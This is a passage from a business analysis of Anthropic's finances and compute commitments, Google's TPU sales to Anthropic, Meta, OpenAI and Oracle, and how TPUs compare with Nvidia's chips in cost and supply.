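The best reply to the concern about circular funding is that customers already pay for most of what Anthropic does. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $16.96 billion and its compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion. A small part of that revenue may be circular, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use or products.

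Anthropic also has a lot of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, stresses that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The public offering then brought in $91.6 billion and the private sale $26.0 billion, before fees. These proceeds and the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September total about $250 billion, not counting anything it has earned or spent since then.

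This settles whether Anthropic can pay its near-term bills, but not whether it can pay all of them. Its commitments to all suppliers total $895.4 billion. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the year from 30 September, which is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate and doesn't include salaries. Anthropic has to keep growing quickly, or its savings will shrink as larger bills arrive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's compute costs are fixed for years, while its customers can leave at any time.

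If growth stalls, Anthropic's shareholders will suffer first, but Broadcom is also heavily exposed. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that a year of Anthropic's commitments equals about 39% of Broadcom's revenue, while a year of the Google Cloud minimum equals about 4% of Alphabet's. Broadcom has also backed much of the debt that pays for the chips, so it could lose a major customer and have to pay for that customer's equipment at the same time. Google would lose a large contract and some of the value of its shares, but it could use or rent out the TPUs in its own data centres.

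### What the competition authorities decided

Competition authorities in the US and UK examined Google's partnership with Anthropic before Anthropic signed these larger contracts. In November 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation because Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

The US Federal Trade Commission studied Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon, and OpenAI's with Microsoft. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the AI companies had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for AI companies to switch providers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about competitors. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

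The US Department of Justice had wanted to force Google to sell its AI investments, including its Anthropic stake, as part of its case against Google's search monopoly. It dropped that demand in March 2025 and asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

None of this amounts to approval of the 2026 contracts. The British decision depended on Google's influence over Anthropic, and Google's shares in Anthropic still carry almost no votes. The American concern about switching is more relevant now that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

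### Running Claude on several kinds of chip

Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. In April 2026 it said that this lets it match each job to the most suitable chip and keeps Claude more resilient. It also said that Amazon was still its primary cloud provider and training partner. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls all this capacity "a single, fungible pool", meaning it can move work between chips. Having several suppliers must also help it negotiate prices, though the minimum commitments weaken that advantage because Anthropic pays even for capacity it doesn't use.

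Using several kinds of chip creates a lot of engineering work, because each kind needs its own tuned code and customers expect the same answers from all of them. Anthropic described problems with this on TPUs in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025 after weeks of complaints about Claude. Two of the three faults affected Claude on TPUs, and the third sent requests to the wrong servers.

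The simpler TPU fault began on 25 August 2025, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and choosing among the likely ones. The misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

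The other fault was in the XLA compiler. To save time, Claude's servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Anthropic had already seen the most probable token occasionally disappear. This happened because XLA ran some steps with 32-bit numbers and others with 16-bit numbers, so different parts of the program could calculate different tokens as the most probable. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024.

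In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had been hiding a separate compiler bug, which made the approximate method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug was hard to catch because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran nearby, or even whether debugging tools were on. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

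Anthropic switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. It admitted that its tests had missed the problems users were reporting. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them reproduce the faults.

The chips were not at fault, and GPU compilers have bugs too. But far fewer companies serve large models on TPUs than on Nvidia's chips, so a TPU customer as big as Anthropic is more likely to be the first to encounter a given bug.

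## Meta, OpenAI and Oracle, and the competition with Nvidia

Until 2026, companies that wanted TPUs normally had to rent them in Google's data centres. In April 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google would consider selling the chips to AI labs, financial firms and high-performance computing users. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that deliveries to customers' data centres began in the second quarter. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, announced the deliveries in July without naming the customers or describing the terms.

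Google sells complete TPU systems. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, describes a system as hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking assembled together, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Other companies have also begun to host TPUs and rent them out, so a customer now has four main ways to get them:

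| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who houses and runs them | Who loses if they stand idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google, unless the customer has made a commitment |
| Purchase of a TPU system | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Lease from Crux AI | Probably Crux AI | Crux AI | The customer until the lease ends, then Crux AI and its lenders |
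| Rental from Oracle | Reportedly Oracle | Oracle | Oracle, unless the customer has made a commitment |

The last two rows are partly inferred from how Crux AI and Oracle are reported to be paying for their chips.

A company that buys a TPU system has already spent the money if it runs out of work, whereas an on-demand customer can stop paying. The owner could try to sell the system, but TPUs depend on Google's compiler and would probably attract fewer buyers than used Nvidia servers. It also needs a building with enough power and cooling. In return, it gets chips that a cloud provider can't reassign, and it can run them for as long as they are worth the cost of electricity.

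### Meta

In November 2025 the US press reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta was in talks to spend billions of dollars on TPUs for its own data centres from 2027, and might rent some from Google Cloud before then.

The rental seems to have come first. By April 2026, Meta had reportedly signed a multi-year contract worth billions of dollars to use TPUs through Google Cloud, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026).

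In October, the Tom's Hardware article *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that Meta was using TPUs to serve AI models in production. If the chips are in Meta's own data centers, as the headline states, Meta is probably one of the buyers Ashkenazi didn't name. Meta serves the models with the new PyTorch version of SGLang, so it can mostly avoid rewriting its code for JAX. This is good evidence that a company with a lot of PyTorch code can use TPUs, but it doesn't establish how much of Meta's computing has moved from Nvidia's chips.

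Meta may soon rent far more TPU capacity. On 2 December, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to two more deals, each worth tens of billions of dollars (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*). One is a five-year lease of about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a venture backed by Blackstone and Alphabet, and the other is for capacity on Google Cloud. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the terms could still change. Meta, Google and Blackstone declined to comment.

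The Crux AI price can be roughly estimated from the power capacity. Anthropic's 2025 agreement implies one kilowatt per chip, so 375 megawatts would power about 375,000 chips, or 16.4 billion chip-hours over five years. Each $10 billion of contract value would then be about 61 cents per chip-hour. The lease would have to cost nearly $90 billion to match Ironwood's list price of $5.40 per chip-hour under a three-year commitment, so Meta is probably getting a large discount. Newer chips may draw more power, which would mean fewer chips and a higher price for each.

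Crux AI would depend heavily on Meta. It plans to rent out 500 megawatts in 2027, and Meta would take three quarters of that. Blackstone put in $5 billion of equity, and Crux AI has asked its banks to raise a $22 billion loan facility to $29 billion because demand is higher than it expected, 财联社 reports. If it borrowed the full amount, debt would make up about 85% of its funding. Meta's rent would be the lenders' main protection until Crux AI found more customers.

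Meta could also rent out chips it doesn't need, since it has been exploring a cloud business that would sell spare capacity. When that plan raised fears of a glut earlier in 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that demand was strong and renting capacity out was more profitable. The business would be a reasonable hedge against a year when Meta needs fewer chips than expected, but it would work much less well in an industry-wide slump, when other companies would be trying to rent out their chips too.

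### OpenAI

OpenAI has been a much less certain TPU customer. Press reports in June 2025 said it had begun renting TPUs through Google Cloud. OpenAI then said it was testing some of the chips but had no plans to use them at scale. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) says Nvidia had reacted by then, and that a new deal between Nvidia and OpenAI followed.

The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs. The Information relied on one unnamed person and could not learn the financial terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) also cites one unnamed person, possibly the same one, and says OpenAI and Google declined to comment. Parekh writes that OpenAI "said" it plans to buy the chips, but neither company had announced anything.

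A job advertisement is firmer evidence of OpenAI's interest. According to Parekh, OpenAI is looking for an engineer to lead the work of optimizing its most advanced models for TPUs, in both training and inference, a role it would hardly need for a small trial.

OpenAI seems to be adding TPUs to a growing range of chips, but even a large TPU order would leave it mostly on Nvidia's chips for years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2026 that OpenAI's existing and planned Nvidia systems would total about 12 gigawatts by 2030 and could reach 16 (财联社, *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU*, 2026). OpenAI is also about to deploy Jalapeño, an inference chip it developed with Broadcom. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip team, used to work on TPUs at Google.

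### Oracle and the smaller hosts

Oracle and Google announced on 27 October 2026 that Oracle would offer TPUs on its own cloud (Oracle, 2026). Sugue (2026), in *Oracle to offer Google TPUs on OCI Cloud from 2027*, calls Oracle the first very large cloud company other than Google to do this. Oracle plans to supply the power and cooling, launch the service in 2027 and add capacity over several years.

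The announcement covers both the 8t and the 8i, according to Parekh, who links to Oracle's text. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) instead reports that the chip models, capacity and prices are undisclosed. The rollout may not start until late 2027, when NAND Research expects both chips to become generally available.

Oracle's TPUs will still connect to each other through Google's networking technology. CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026) explains that the chips exchange data over copper cables and optical links. Google's optical switches save power by steering light with tiny mirrors instead of converting it to electrical signals and back, as ordinary optical networks do at each switch. Oracle's own network, Acceleron, connects the TPU cluster to the rest of the data centre. A company that keeps its records in an Oracle database could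 therefore run a model on TPUs in the same building, without copying the data to Google Cloud.

Parekh writes that, according to The Information, Oracle is buying the chips for large customers it shares with Google. If so, Oracle bears the loss on any TPUs it can't rent out. It also plans to offer OpenAI's Jalapeño and chips from Cerebras, a US company that makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, which spreads that risk over several suppliers.

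Smaller cloud companies also host TPUs. Fluidstack, which specialises in renting out AI chips, already runs them in its data centres. Google has reportedly tried to persuade similar companies, including some backed by Nvidia, to do the same (Chen, 2026, *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*). Crux AI, which launched in September 2026, is meant to be much bigger. It has hired Alan Duong, who used to lead data-centre construction at Meta, to build several gigawatts of capacity, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google и Blackstone запустили Crux AI*.

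### How much money TPUs bring in

Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% to $24.77 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026), and 103% to $30.71 billion in the third, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its third-quarter operating income was $11.12 billion, up from $3.59 billion a year earlier.

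Alphabet doesn't report a separate figure for TPUs. In July, Ashkenazi said Alphabet had begun to recognise a small amount of revenue from TPU orders and expected more in 2027. By October, the company called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth.

Most of Google Cloud's revenue comes from services, including TPU rental. Kurian said in October that Google Cloud Platform, the main rental business, accounted for the "vast majority" of third-quarter revenue. These statements contradict a July 2026 claim that Google Cloud's revenue came mainly from selling TPUs. That claim was based on a sentence that was only about product revenue, the part that comes from selling goods.

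Google Cloud took in about $15.55 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, and Kurian named Google Cloud Platform as the strongest contributor to that growth. If TPU systems are counted separately from Google Cloud Platform, as Kurian's wording suggests, they added less than half of the increase, so at most about $7.8 billion and possibly far less.

Google Cloud's backlog of signed but undelivered business is harder to interpret. It exceeded $500 billion in the second quarter, according to 财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026). *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) gives 3.7 trillion for the third quarter, apparently in yuan, which would also be a little over $500 billion. The backlog covers every kind of cloud contract, so it doesn't measure TPU orders. It may also depend heavily on Anthropic, whose minimum commitment would account for more than a fifth of it.

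In September Kurian told investors that Google's TPU business was twice the size of its nearest rival's among the large cloud companies, ServerNews reports. That comparison leaves out Nvidia, whose data-centre business took in $51.2 billion in one quarter in autumn 2025. A year later, all of Google Cloud, including its storage, software and rented Nvidia chips, brought in much less than that.

### Cost and speed

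Ironwood's published specifications are close to those of the Nvidia chips it was built to compete with. Google gives Ironwood's peak 8-bit speed as 4,614 teraflops, and Nvidia gives the B200's as about 4,500. The B200 can also work with 4-bit numbers at twice that speed, which helps with models that tolerate such low precision.

Google compares its next chips with its own older chip, Ironwood, so its figures are little help in a comparison with Nvidia. According to NAND Research, Google says the 8t gives about 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood, and the 8i gives 80% more inference per dollar. Kurian has claimed that TPUs pay for themselves faster than GPUs, but Google has an interest in that comparison.

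The best-known independent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. In November 2025 it calculated that a large outside customer's cost per chip-hour was about 30% lower for Ironwood than for Nvidia's GB200, and about 40% lower than for the newer GB300. SemiAnalysis modeled hardware, power and financing costs but did not time the same job on both kinds of chip, so a customer that used its TPUs less efficiently than its GPUs could lose much of the saving.

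Two of the contracts also suggest that TPU systems cost less than Nvidia's. Parekh reports Huang as saying that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Spread over 12 gigawatts, that is about $50 billion per gigawatt. The first vehicle that bought TPU systems for Anthropic paid at most $35 billion per gigawatt, or 30% less. The comparison is crude because the two prices may include different equipment, and a gigawatt measures electricity, not useful work. If Nvidia's systems did 43% more work with the same power, the two would cost the same per unit of work.

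So TPUs are probably cheaper for customers that can order enormous numbers of them and tune their own software. The evidence that they save money for an ordinary business paying list prices is much weaker. The comparison is also changing, since Nvidia has a newer generation, Rubin. Google Cloud plans to offer Rubin alongside its TPUs, according to Mujtaba's *Google Bets On The Agentic AI Era With Its AI Hypercomputer*.

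### What keeps customers with Nvidia

Moving software to TPUs has become easier, as Meta's use of SGLang suggests, but tuning large models for them still takes specialists. OpenAI is recruiting one, and Anthropic found compiler bugs even after years of using the chips. The largest labs can spread the cost of these engineers over billions of dollars of computing. For a company that spends $1 million a year on chips, a 30% saving is $300,000, which might pay for one engineer.

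Nvidia's chips are also available in far more places. ServeTheHome noted in April 2026 that Nvidia's chips were in workstations and in corporate and cloud data centres, while TPUs were still mostly inside Google's own infrastructure. A developer can write a program on a desktop Nvidia card and later run it on almost any large cloud. The deals with Oracle and Crux AI narrow this gap at the top of the market, but they don't provide a TPU for desktop use.

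Nvidia has also invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, and in August 2026 it agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that will use only Nvidia chips, according to Parekh. Broadcom and Google help to finance Anthropic's TPUs in much the same way. When a supplier offers credit on this scale, a customer's choice of chip is weaker evidence that the chip is better, whether the customer chooses Nvidia's chips or Google's.

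Nvidia responded publicly to the reports about Meta in November 2025. It said it was delighted by Google's success and still supplied Google. It also claimed to be a generation ahead of the industry, with the only platform that ran every AI model everywhere. The claim about breadth is fair, although "every" is an exaggeration. The claim to be a generation ahead is harder to accept for Ironwood, because the two companies' own speed figures are close.

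A lab that could credibly move part of its work to Google's TPUs is in a better position to negotiate with Nvidia, even if it hardly uses them. OpenAI rented TPUs in 2025 before reaching a new deal with Nvidia, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the rental caused the deal.

### Buying from a rival

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google's Gemini models. When chips are scarce, Google has to choose between supplying its own researchers and supplying these competitors. A rival that relies on TPUs could run short of capacity just when it needs to train its next model.

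On the July earnings call, Pichai said Google's first concern was "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier", and that TPU sales would grow with demand, within those limits. Ghoshal reports that Google still keeps most of its TPUs, either for its own work or to rent out on Google Cloud, but that description doesn't show how many are available to tenants.

Google answers the objection mainly on commercial grounds. Kurian says putting TPUs in other companies' data centres lets Google reach more customers, and Google argues that demand for AI computing exceeds what any single cloud provider can house, according to EconoTimes. More hosts would help with shortages of buildings and electricity, but not with a shortage of chips, because Google would still decide how many each host receives.

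Contracts offer better protection than these assurances. A customer that already has TPU systems in its own data centre can keep using them whatever Google decides about later orders. A customer that reserves cloud capacity at least has a legal claim to it, while one that rents on demand has little protection. Even a customer that owns its TPUs needs Google for compiler updates and the next generation of chips.

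Nvidia also decides who gets its scarce chips, and it has invested in some of the companies waiting for them. But it doesn't depend on a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT or Claude, so it has less reason to limit a lab's supply because the lab's models are too good. This gives OpenAI and Anthropic a strong reason to keep buying from Nvidia even where TPUs are cheaper.
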